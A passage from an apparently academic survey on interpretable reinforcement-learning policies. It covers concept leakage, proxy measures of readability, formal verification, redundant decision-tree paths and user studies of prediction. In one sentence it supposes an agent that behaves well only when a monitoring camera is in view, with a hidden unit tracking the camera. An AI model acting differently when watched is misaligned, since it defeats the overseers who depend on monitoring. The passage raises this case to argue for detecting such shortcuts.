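Kalampalikis and colleagues provide a way to measure reliance on unnamed units, which they call a side channel. Their concept channel importance is

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y),

where φ_c and φ_y are the average contributions of the concepts and the side channel to predictive performance. A value near 1 means that the model relies mostly on its concepts. Randomly switching off the side channel during training raised this number, and models with higher values gained more from interventions. Reporting it for the 500 unnamed units would have addressed much of the objection to them. As an average, though, it could still miss a side channel that matters only in rare states, such as the moments before a pole falls.

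Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the safety objections to leakage. One is that leaked information can help a model learn shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Another is that interventions may stop working when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga calls these concerns legitimate but leaves them out because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is fair in a debate about concept-based models, but less helpful to someone who chose a concept-based policy in order to detect shortcuts. For example, if an agent behaved well only when a monitoring camera was in view, an unnamed unit could encode whether the camera was present while every named concept remained accurate.

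### Concepts inside policies

The leakage experiments above mostly concern classifiers, but policies with concept bottlenecks raise the same issues. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of robots to play tag. Their concepts include whether an opponent is within range, which opponent to chase and what strategy the other team is using. One version of the policy relies on concepts alone. Another drops the concepts for opponents' relative positions and orientations, and adds a layer without named concepts, called a residual, for other information. A robot presumably needs the dropped concepts to chase anyone, so the residual probably carries them.

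Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that a larger residual makes a policy less interpretable, but they do not fully analyze interpretability. To keep the residual from duplicating the concepts, they reduce the correlation between the two, which removes only linear relationships. For example, if a concept is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it. They also often had to accept partial decorrelation to keep training stable.

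The "strategy" concept suits McDermott's exercise. Its three values correspond to three scripts, in which the attacking team moves randomly, sweeps left or sweeps right. A name like "script number" would be more accurate for a unit that tells these apart. Someone who reads "strategy" might expect the robots to recognise a new plan, but against a fourth script the policy could only divide its probability among the three existing values.

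A policy can also earn a high reward with inaccurate concepts. In the video game Pong, one of the simpler methods Ye and colleagues used for comparison reached 98 percent of the top reward even though its concept values were wrong 54 percent of the time. The error rate is high partly because the scoring was strict. The ball's vertical position, for example, can take 176 values, and a miss by one counts as an error. In Boxing, by contrast, the researchers accepted any value within five pixels. Many of the Pong errors may therefore be harmless, but the error rate does not show how many.

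Averages over different units can be equally hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, to label the concepts in cart-pole. Its mean squared error of 0.01 for the pole's angle looks small but corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 radians, or six degrees. The run ends at 12 degrees, and the two-test policy has a threshold at about one degree. The policy trained on these labels earned 6 percent of the top reward. Newer models may label images more accurately, but an average that combines angles with speeds would still be a poor way to check their accuracy.

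*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that image classifiers can predict final labels well but concepts poorly when a model supplies the concept labels used to train them. On a dataset of coloured shapes, one such classifier scored 0.96 for its final labels but only 0.31 for its concepts. A classifier trained on experts' concept labels scored 0.99 for both.

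Most tree-based and logical policies do not learn concepts from images. Ye and colleagues observe that rule-based methods assume either that the state is already interpretable or that someone has specified the policy in advance. A simulator can supply named objects directly, but a robot needs a camera and an object detector. The detector acts as the concept predictor g, and its outputs need the same tests as any other concept. Systems such as SCoBots compute concepts from detected objects, so the detector's errors carry over into those concepts.

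Logical policies can also contain learned concepts, even if those concepts look like fixed vocabulary. The rules of NUDGE, the logical system described earlier, include the condition "close by", and a function outside the printed rule computes the degree to which it holds. If training adjusted such a function to increase reward, "close by" could come to mean "at a distance where jumping is useful". If the function also had access to an enemy's speed, it might give a fast enemy a higher value than a slow one at the same distance. Plotting the function's value against distance, with everything else fixed, would show whether the name is still accurate.

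### Accuracy in the states the policy reaches

Like fidelity, concept accuracy depends on which states researchers test. An untrained agent tends to stay near its starting point, so a concept predictor trained on its early experience may be unreliable in the states a skilled agent reaches. Ye and colleagues therefore spread their labels over several rounds and collect new states with the improved policy each time. On cart-pole, using all 500 labels in one round gave 53 percent of the top reward and a mean squared concept error of 0.08. Spreading them over four rounds gave the top reward and an error of 0.02.

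The difference was larger in DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. When the researchers labelled the first 300 states the agent encountered, 46 percent of the final policy's concept values were wrong. Their full method, which also selects varied and uncertain states for labelling, reduced this to 5 percent with the same number of labels. They measured both error rates on states from the trained policy's own episodes, which are the states that matter to someone reading the policy as it runs.

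As with fidelity, an average over those episodes can hide errors in rare but dangerous states, so researchers should also report concept accuracy for the states where a wrong action would reduce reward the most.

Correcting concepts during a run also takes the policy to new states, so the benefit has to be measured in reward as well as in accuracy. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing concepts by how much they affect decisions. The researchers deliberately undertrained their policies and concept predictors, then corrected a random subset of the concepts. In cart-pole, policies with concepts chosen by this method earned 40 percent more reward after correction than the alternatives. In Boxing, the advantage was 0.5 percent. Showing that corrections help in one game is therefore little evidence that they would help in another.

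## Measures computed without human readers

A policy can use accurate concepts and still be too long or intricate for anyone to follow. Testing it on readers takes time and money, so many papers instead compute a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for understandability, such as the number of tests in a decision tree. A proxy measure is cheap and repeatable, but it is evidence about readers only if someone has shown that it is related to what readers can do.

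### Size and depth

Two papers can report the same node count for trees of different sizes because they may count nodes differently. A tree with n yes-or-no tests has n + 1 leaves, for 2n + 1 nodes in total. The 769-node tree that Bastani and colleagues trained for Pong therefore has 384 tests, if they counted leaves as nodes. Kohler and colleagues label their smallest trees as having four nodes but allow them up to eight leaves, which requires seven tests.

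Size measures how much there is to read in total, but a reader who wants a single action follows only one path. Depth is the length of the longest path. The typical path can be much shorter, and its length depends on which states arise:

average path length = sum over all leaves of (share of states that reach the leaf) × (tests on the way to it).

The two-test pole policy needs one test when the pole leans left by more than about a degree and two tests otherwise. If the pole leans that far left in 30 percent of states, the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 tests.

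Worst-case and average path length can rank the same two trees in opposite orders. The balanced tree and the chain compared earlier each have 31 tests. Every path in the balanced tree has five tests, while the chain's longest path has 31. But if each test in the chain settles the action in half of the remaining states, its average path has only about two tests. Someone who spot-checks ordinary decisions would probably prefer the chain, but someone who investigates accidents might not, because rare states have the longest paths in it.

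It isn't clear which measure matters more to people. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 method by Lage and colleagues that includes user studies in the training of decision trees. The method ended up optimising different proxies, such as node count or average path length, for different datasets.

All these counts also treat every test alike. In lunar lander, which has eight state variables, an oblique test can require eight multiplications, but it adds one test to the tree, just as "angle > 0.1" does.

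### Running time and bytes

Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that would work for any kind of policy, and they chose two to match Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

Timing the policies as they come would mostly compare software libraries, so Kohler and colleagues first "unfold" each policy. They rewrite it as plain Python that performs one operation after another, with no array operations or library calls. One example is a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. Before unfolding, the policy is a single call to a prediction function. Afterwards, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

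```
push left:   0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
no push:    −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right: −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right, the direction the car is already moving. Computing the scores takes six multiplications, which do not appear in the original one-line call.

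Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same values even when they had very different numbers of parameters, probably because the fixed overhead of a library call far outweighed the arithmetic. After unfolding, larger policies scored as less interpretable than smaller ones, as earlier user studies would suggest.

The researchers then distilled neural networks from a public collection into 15 types of policy: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and small neural networks in four sizes. This produced roughly 40,000 policies, of which about 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

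Trees scored as more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size in bytes. No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and interpretability on every task, whichever measure the researchers used. A neural network did best on lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong. Simpler policies didn't always earn less reward, and on Pong only the simpler policies solved the game.

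None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 variables. Kohler and colleagues say this supports the view that interpretable policies are hard to compute for tasks with many variables. The evidence is fairly thin, because they ran each of two distillation methods only five times per Atari game, compared with 50 times per classic control task, and their largest trees and networks were small. A larger tree or a different training method might succeed, although the resulting policy might then be too long to read.

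The number of state variables seems to matter for the solved tasks. In a model fitted to predict each measure from features of the task, it accounted for 81 percent of the total importance for running time and 36 percent for size. A researcher who wants a readable policy may therefore gain more by finding a state with fewer variables than by changing the training algorithm.

Kohler and colleagues validated their method without human readers, by checking that its results agreed with earlier studies and arguments. Trees scored better than networks on running time, which matches user studies of classifiers. Networks sometimes scored better on size, as Lipton argued they could. Earlier work already supported both orderings, so agreement with it is a weak test. A more informative test would have been to predict which of two particular policies readers would follow more accurately, and then check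 the prediction with readers.

Both measures also differ from human effort in predictable ways. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.0137 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person takes longer to do the multiplication. Renaming s[2] as pole_angle makes the program easier to read but adds six bytes each time the variable appears. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by writing all policies in the same style, but byte counts from papers with different styles would not be comparable.

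Loops are harder to handle. If a program has a loop that runs once for every enemy on the screen, the unfolded version repeats the instructions for each enemy and changes length during the game, even though a person needs to read the loop only once. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that policies with such loops would need a different unfolding procedure. Their method therefore doesn't yet suit programs that are short because they use loops well.

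Kohler and colleagues also added up running time over entire episodes, since an operator may have to follow a policy over a whole run. The trade-offs looked the same, but the researchers warn that such totals can be misleading. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, a better policy finishes sooner and so gets a lower total, even if each decision is just as hard to follow.

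### Operation counts and human performance

Slack and colleagues connected a computed measure to people. The measure is the number of operations a program performs to get a model's output for one input. In a decision tree, each test involves looking up a value, checking whether the program has reached a leaf, and choosing a branch. Their examples take 17 operations for a path of five tests and 32 for a path of ten, which fits the formula 3d + 2 for a path of d tests. By this formula, the two-test pole policy takes five operations when the path has one test and eight when it has both.

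In one study, 1,000 people worked with three kinds of classifier: decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into probabilities) and small neural networks. Each participant worked out an output by hand and then judged how a small change to the input would affect it. The analysis included only the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

People took longer on both tasks as the number of operations rose, sometimes spending over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with operation count only for trees, although the paper's abstract states the trend without this restriction. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap, so the study could not separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model.

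This is some of the best support for Kohler and colleagues' timings, because the running time of plain Python depends largely on how many instructions the program executes. If one tree takes longer to run than another, people will probably take longer to follow it too. The support is much weaker for comparing a tree with a network, because about a third of a tree's operations are leaf checks, which a reader does at a glance, while many of a network's operations are multiplications of decimals.

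Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, but they note that only their neural networks were that large, so the number of operations may not have caused the difficulty. By their way of counting, a decision tree would pass 100 operations on a path of 33 tests. Following 33 comparisons is tedious, but it is a different task from working through a neural network with a calculator.

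### Rebuilding a program from its description

Counts cannot detect a short program that is deliberately obscure. The method of Bashir and colleagues, in which one language model describes a program and another rebuilds it from the description, tries to measure clarity more directly. They call the result the LINT score, short for "LLM-based interpretability". For a set of n programs it is

LINT = (1/n) × sum of B(original program, rebuilt program),

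where B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1. A third model checks the description for programming jargon, because otherwise the first could simply dictate the code. It could even dictate the weights of a neural network, which would then score as perfectly interpretable.

The first test used ten standard programming problems, such as sorting a list and playing noughts and crosses. Each had a plain solution and an obscure one that had won a prize in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where entrants compete to write unreadable programs. GPT-4, the 2023 model used in all the experiments, rebuilt every plain program and none of the obscure ones. Judging by line count would have got at least one pair wrong, because the plain program for listing subsets has 13 lines and the obscure one has four.

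The second test used 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94 percent of the states the originals reached. A different program picked at random from the same 20 agreed with the original 73 percent of the time, because many decisions in this game are routine. The baseline for judging agreement is therefore about 73 percent rather than 0.

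Bashir and colleagues then padded the policies with instructions that had no effect. Adding 10 useless lines lowered the agreement to 87 percent, and adding 23 lowered it to 73 percent. With the heavier padding, a program rebuilt from a description was no closer to the original than the random one had been. The score moved in the right direction, but a line count would have done the same. Of the two tests, only the one with the contest programs shows that LINT can detect something that a measure of size would miss.

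A successful reconstruction does not require a good explanation. One MicroRTS policy prioritizes training workers by placing that instruction in an inner loop. The English description doesn't mention this priority, and the rebuilt program puts the instruction elsewhere. The two programs still behave alike, because early in a match the player can't afford anything that would compete with workers. A person who learned the policy from the description would predict its moves in ordinary matches but wouldn't know what it does when resources are scarce and several purchases are possible.

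To test for guessing, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to write a good policy for the same map without a description. The resulting programs matched the originals' results against 42 percent of opponents, compared with 84 percent for the programs rebuilt from descriptions, so the descriptions carried information in these experiments.

This conclusion may not hold for newer models, which read code better than most people. A model that can decipher the contest entries would give the plain and obscure versions the same perfect score, even though the programs had not changed. The entries are also public, so a model may recognise one and recall what it does without working through the code.

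Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what individual parts of language models do, and it seemed to reproduce published explanations fairly well. But the model had apparently memorised the findings for at least one of the six tasks and could infer others from superficial cues.

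With a strong model, the LINT score now mostly measures whether a program's behaviour can be described in plain English at all. A low score is still a useful warning if the model knows the programming language well, but a high score is little evidence that people can understand the program.

To reduce the effect of memory, evaluators could change one instruction in a familiar program and check whether the description changes accordingly. They could also use the score only to compare versions of the same program, with the same model each time. Bashir and colleagues advise against training a system to maximise the score, because the system could learn to produce descriptions that communicate the code without explaining it.

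### Properties that software can prove

A different approach is to ask what software can establish about a policy. The proof by Bastani and colleagues that a tree never loses their toy version of Pong shows how this works. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that the ball starts somewhere in the upper half of the screen.
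2. Show that, whatever its exact position and speed, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps without getting past the paddle.
3. Treat each return as a new start, so the same argument applies again, however long the game lasts.

The second step is the hard one, because there are infinitely many starting positions. The researchers write this step as linear inequalities and give them to the solver. If the solver establishes that no starting position leads to a loss, the claim is proved.

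Their other results are more limited. For a version of cart-pole in which the cart moves to the right, the formula for keeping the pole up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. A separate analysis, also using an approximation, calculates a region from which the system settles back to its goal. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for the game's motion, so they could verify only robustness, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the tree's action.

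A proof that a policy has a property can remove the need to read the policy to check for it. An operator who has never seen the Pong tree can rely on it not to lose, provided that the real game matches the proof's assumptions. Someone still has to check that "never loses" is the right requirement and that the ball never travels slower than the assumed minimum. The requirement and assumptions are much shorter than a large tree, and they stay the same if the researchers retrain the policy.

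The same proof does not show that anyone understands the policy. It would be just as valid for a tree with 30,000 tests, or for a neural network if the solver could handle it. An operator who relies on the proof may still not know where the paddle will go next, or whether it will jerk back and forth on the way. The policy's simple form may be why the solver finished in a reasonable time, but that only shows that the form made the policy easier to verify.

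Kohler and colleagues say that choosing properties that cover every risk is an open problem. For lunar lander, one could check whether the policy ever pushes towards the ground when the craft is already low. They instead generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in one range leads to an action in another, and timed a solver on small neural networks. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became more interpretable by the study's two measures. This result relates verification time to computed interpretability scores, so it does not validate either as a measure of human understanding.

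### How hard it is to answer questions about a policy

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned this approach into a general definition. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question is a computationally easier problem for the first class. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and the pole policy fits if its inputs are the answers to its two tests. Suppose that the pole is not leaning left but is swinging left fast, so the policy pushes left. Their four questions are then:

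- *What is the smallest change that would alter the action?* One change is enough, namely that the pole stops swinging left fast.
- *What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the action?* The fast swing to the left is enough by itself.
- *Does a given set of facts guarantee the action?* "Not leaning left" does not, because the policy pushes right if the swing is slow.
- *If some facts are fixed, how many of the remaining possibilities lead to a given action?* With "not leaning left" fixed, one of the two possibilities leads to a push to the right.

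In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given set | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
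| Count possibilities | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. For coNP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample is easy to check. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

The smallest change is easy to find in a tree because a program can work upwards from the leaves. It gives a leaf the value 0 if its action differs from the current one and infinity if the action is the same. At each test, it takes the value of the branch that the current state follows or one plus the value of the other branch, whichever is smaller. For the pole, the velocity test gets the smaller of infinity and 1 + 0, which is 1. The angle test gets the smaller of 1 and 1 + infinity, so the answer is 1. A neural network has no such branches, and a change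 in its output may depend on any combination of inputs.

If P ≠ NP and some related conjectures hold, trees are easier than networks on all four questions, which supports the common belief that trees are more interpretable. Linear models are easier than networks on three questions and in the same complexity class on counting. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because each is easier than the other on one question. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. For a restricted type of network, they show this difference between networks with 36 layers and those with 6.

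These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they reveal little about any particular small policy. For instance, a network with four yes-or-no inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, which anyone could list. The results also don't measure human effort. Barceló and colleagues present them as a comparison between a formal notion and folk wisdom about a subjective one, and don't claim to have found the right definition. Later papers extend the approach to other models. For example, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions from their inputs.

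### Tests on a path that make no difference

The pole example also reveals a problem with treating a path through a tree as the reason for an action. When the pole is not leaning left but is swinging left fast, the path is:

```
pole angle > -0.02 ?          yes
angular velocity > -0.30 ?    no
action:                       push left
```

The first test makes no difference here, because the policy would still have pushed left if the pole had been leaning left. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. Neither test can be removed from the tree, however, without changing what it does in some other state.

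A larger tree makes the problem easier to see. With invented names for the variables, one of their examples describes a robot that stops if a person is near and it is moving fast, or if its battery is low and it is at the charger:

```
person near?
├─ no:   battery low?
│        ├─ no:   go
│        └─ yes:  at charger?
│                 ├─ no:   go
│                 └─ yes:  stop
└─ yes:  moving fast?
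         ├─ yes:  stop
         └─ no:   battery low?
                  ├─ no:   go
                  └─ yes:  at charger?
                           ├─ no:   go
                           └─ yes:  stop
```

Suppose a person is near and the robot is moving slowly, with a low battery, at the charger. The path to "stop" tests all four conditions, but the last two are enough. Every path to "go" requires either that the battery is not low or that the robot is not at the charger, so the robot would stop whatever the person's position or its own speed. Someone reading the path might still conclude that the robot stopped partly because of the person.

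A path in a decision tree can test every input even when one input is enough to explain the decision. For example, a policy might brake a vehicle if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, a "yes" means the vehicle brakes, and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine sensors. The tree must therefore contain a path with nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the last answer alone is the reason for braking. A logical rule can express the same policy in one line.

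Redundant paths are common in practice. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, tested two tree-learning programs on a wide range of public classification datasets and found that, on average, 32.1 percent of paths were redundant with one program and 46.9 percent with the other. In trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible, 55 to 75 percent of paths were redundant. One path in these trees had five tests when two were enough.

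Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The definition matters because a path with redundant tests still leads to the right action, so the redundancy doesn't stop a reader from predicting what the policy will do. But it misleads a reader who wants to know why the policy acted, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

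The problem is also easy to fix. Software can remove conditions from a path one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different action. In the 2022 experiments, this took a fraction of a second per tree on average. The method finds a set from which no other condition can be removed, but starting with a different condition might have led to a smaller set. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is computationally hard, even for trees.

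Researchers who print a tree could therefore print the shortened reason next to each leaf. The shortened reasons are harder to use in place of the tree, because they may overlap. For the robot, "person near and moving fast" and "battery low and at the charger" can both be true. If the software has shortened the reasons correctly, both lead to the same action and the overlap is harmless.

### Comparisons that proxies can settle

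Proxy measures work best for comparing policies of the same kind that use the same variables. If pruning a tree shortens some paths without changing any of its actions, the pruned tree is easier to read, and no study is needed to show this. The earlier comparison between SYMPOL's trees and distilled trees about six times as large is nearly as clear, provided SYMPOL's trees also have shorter paths. The size of the difference also matters, since Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length among the short formulas they tested.

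Large values can also rule out some claims, because nobody will keep 384 tests in mind at once or work out the three mountain-car scores at a glance. Small values are less conclusive, since a short program can still be obscure, as the four-line contest entry was.

A proof can show whether two policies satisfy the same property, even if one is a tree and the other a network, but not which one people understand better. Running time and size can't show this reliably either, because they can rank the two differently for simplicity and neither accounts for the difference between a comparison and a multiplication.

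For trees, a paper should report the total number of tests, the longest path length and the average path length over the states the policy visits, and explain how it counts them. If one tree is lower on all three measures, the comparison is probably reliable. If the measures disagree, as they do for the chain and the balanced tree, the researchers need to ask people to use both trees.

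## Whether people can predict what a policy will do

Node counts and running times are at best predictors of how well people can work with a policy. A simulatability test, in which people see the policy and a state and name the action it would take, gives more direct evidence of whether they can predict what the policy will do.

### How the test works

For the two-test pole policy, a test might run like this:

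1. Researchers recruit readers who resemble the people who will rely on the policy, such as machine operators, and leave out anyone who helped to train it.
2. Each reader gets the policy exactly as the paper prints it, with the meaning of each variable. The researchers decide whether readers can keep it in view and use a calculator.
3. The researchers draw states by a rule they fixed beforehand, such as 20 random states from the policy's own runs.
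4. For each state, readers name the next push. If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and swings left at 0.40 radians per second, the answer is "left", because −0.40 is not above −0.30.
5. The score is the share of answers that match what the policy does, whether or not the policy's action is sensible.

A prediction score means little unless readers know what score to expect from guessing. Cart-pole has two actions, so a guesser gets half the answers right on average. With only five questions, a guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, and the chance that at least one of 15 guessers gets a perfect score is 38 percent.

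The chance level can also be much higher than the number of actions suggests. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) lists the actions one network takes in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game with nine actions. Random guessing would score 11 percent, but the network takes action 6 in seven of the first ten states listed, so always answering "6" would score 70 percent on those states.

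Some participants will also predict well because they know the task. Most people can work out that a pole falling to the right needs a push to the right without seeing the policy. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. They also suggest telling some participants the agent's next action, to check that people can use the information at all.

The other participants in a prediction test must not see material that states the policy's action. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a language model writes explanations of single decisions, and each explanation names the chosen action. Such an explanation might help an operator, but a prediction test that included it would measure only whether people can copy the action from the text.

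### Tracing one action and forecasting many

Tracing means applying the written policy to a given state. Forecasting several actions is harder because the reader also has to work out the new state before predicting each later action.

Suppose a run of cart-pole starts with the pole upright and still. In the standard simulator, pushing the cart to the right swings the pole to the left, and one push changes the angular velocity of a nearly upright pole by about 0.29 radians per second. The two-test policy then acts as follows:

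| Step | Angle | Angular velocity | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | −0.293 | Right |
| 3 | −0.006 | −0.585 | Left |
| 4 | −0.018 | −0.295 | Right |
| 5 | −0.023 | −0.593 | Left |

Anyone who has the two middle columns can fill in the last one, but a reader who has only the first row must also calculate the physics precisely. Someone who rounds 0.293 to 0.3 will expect a velocity of −0.30 at step 2, which fails the test "above −0.30", and will wrongly predict a push to the left. Every state they predict after that will be wrong too, even though they understood both tests.

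Even without this effect, small errors compound over a sequence of actions, as they do when a distilled tree imitates a network. A reader who predicts each action correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, has an 8 percent chance of predicting fifty in a row. High accuracy on single states is therefore weak evidence that an operator can predict what a machine will do over the next minute.

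A useful forecast need not list every action. Gyevnar and Towers note that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so individual actions reveal little about the larger plan. They suggest also asking people to predict sub-goals, meaning what the agent is trying to achieve over the next few actions, such as overtaking a slow car. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, however, so researchers may have to choose and label the correct answers by hand.

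### Trees, text and programs

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of presenting a driving policy. The study assigned each of 231 people recruited through Mechanical Turk one format: a decision tree, a description in ordinary prose, a simplified and indented version of that prose, or a program of if-else statements.

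Participants first watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They then watched four eight-second clips and, after each one, predicted the car's next set of actions by choosing from five options, including "none of the above". They also rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions with the policy in front of them. Random guessing would average 0.8 correct answers out of four.

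When people could see the policy, those with the tree got about 1.3 more answers right than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the original text. These differences are large for a four-question test but imprecise. The advantage over the simplified text could plausibly be anywhere from half an answer to two answers.

The questions required more than tracing, because participants had to judge the state from a video and predict a short sequence. But the tree was small, and it came from a collection that paid online workers wrote by filling in a form with 15 boxes, enough for seven tests and eight actions. The result supports trees as a readable format, though it does not show that reinforcement learning produces readable trees.

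Tambwekar and colleagues also computed a score that combines accuracy with confidence. They gave each answer a confidence between 0.2 and 1, which they added if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. The final score was the total with the policy in view minus the total without it. Both the tree and the program scored higher than the simplified text.

This score can rise even when people's predictions don't improve. Someone who gets all four answers right both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, gains 1.6 points. Someone who improves from two right answers at a confidence of 0.6 to three at 0.8 gains the same amount. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret, and it differs significantly only between the tree and the two texts.

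Tambwekar and colleagues report that participants with little computing experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, but the estimates leave some doubt about whether the order reversed. Across the study, participants scored 2.52 points higher with the tree than with the text, and the estimate for inexperienced participants was 2.16 points in favour of the text. The researchers call this second estimate an interaction effect, which in a regression usually means an adjustment to the main difference. If so, inexperienced participants still did slightly better with the tree than with the text, by about 0.36 points, and about equally well with the program and the text.

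On either reading, the tree's large advantage came from people with more computing experience. If a laboratory tests a tree on its own engineers and then gives it to machine operators, the operators may not get the same advantage.

### Faster than a network

Researchers can ask people to predict a policy's actions without reporting how well they do it. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network as cart-pole policies. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed them, and reported the ratings and times but not the number of correct predictions.

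Participants rated the tree and the rule list well above the network and finished much faster with them. The order of the three policies by time was very consistent across participants. The test statistic was 26, and it would have reached its maximum of 30 only if that order had been the same for all 15 people.

This comparison used a simplified version of the trained network. The trained network had no hidden layer and no activation functions, so it only compared weighted sums of the four state variables. Silva and colleagues still considered it too frustrating and reduced its weights to on-or-off values. Participants who saw the original afterwards said they would have given up on it. The simplification makes the result on effort more convincing, because the tree and the rule list took less effort than even the easier version of the network.

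Speed is hard to interpret without accuracy, however, because the fastest way to answer is to guess. Hurried readers of the two-test policy might also easily decide that −0.25 is below −0.30. If such mistakes are common, people could answer quickly using a tree and like it while often misreading it.

### When the questions do not fit the tree

Qian and Zhao defined an accuracy measure. They distilled a Ms. Pac-Man network into a decision tree and recruited 30 people with prior training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw game states with the tree and named the action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The follow-up by Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants, and its appendix charts the participants' answers to each of the four questions.

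Those answers are hard to use as evidence about the tree in the follow-up paper, because the questions seem to be about a different tree. The printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the worked example continues with features 7 and 11. The four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. The tree in Qian and Zhao's worked example uses these features, testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then feature 4 and feature 2. The researchers may have kept the questions from the first study after they changed the method and the tree.

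Another mismatch in the follow-up is that Qian and colleagues printed the trees only three tests deep, to make them readable, but reported rewards and fidelity for the full trees. Readers could therefore predict the printed tree's output perfectly and still be wrong about what the full tree would do. A prediction test should score answers against the policy that acts, and the paper should print the questions beside the exact tree participants saw.

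### Confidence, liking and accuracy

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its actionability, which they define as its ability to affect human behaviour. Ratings of clarity or satisfaction may depend on who answers and how researchers word the questions. Researchers also tend to borrow questionnaires without much grounding in survey design, which can introduce bias. A count of people's correct predictions about the policy is easier for another laboratory to reproduce and compare.

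In the study by Tambwekar and colleagues, participants predicted best with the tree but rated the simplified text as significantly more useful. They rated the program as harder to use than any other format, and one participant said it had made them "second guess" their initial choice.

The introductory video is even clearer evidence that ratings can reflect something other than the policy. The same policy drove the car in every video, but half the videos ended with a crash and half with the car finishing the course. People who saw the successful run had a more favourable attitude towards the explanation they later received. The ending had no such effect on the other measures, including prediction. A demonstration that ends well may therefore improve some ratings in a user study without helping anyone understand the policy.

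The cart-pole study provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Both the tree and the rule list beat the network, the tree by more in ratings and the rule list by more in speed. With 15 people this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

Ratings are still useful because an operator who finds a tree unpleasant may never consult it, even if it would make their predictions accurate. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to collect both ratings and performance measures, and to check whether people's confidence matches their performance, because someone who confidently believes something false about an agent can be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

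Suppose two engineers each predict 14 of 20 pushes correctly. The first is confident about those 14 and unsure about the other six, and the second is equally confident about all 20. The first knows when to stop and check, but the second will act on six wrong predictions. The two would look equal in a paper that reports only accuracy, and the second would look better in one that reports only average confidence.

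### Which states to ask about

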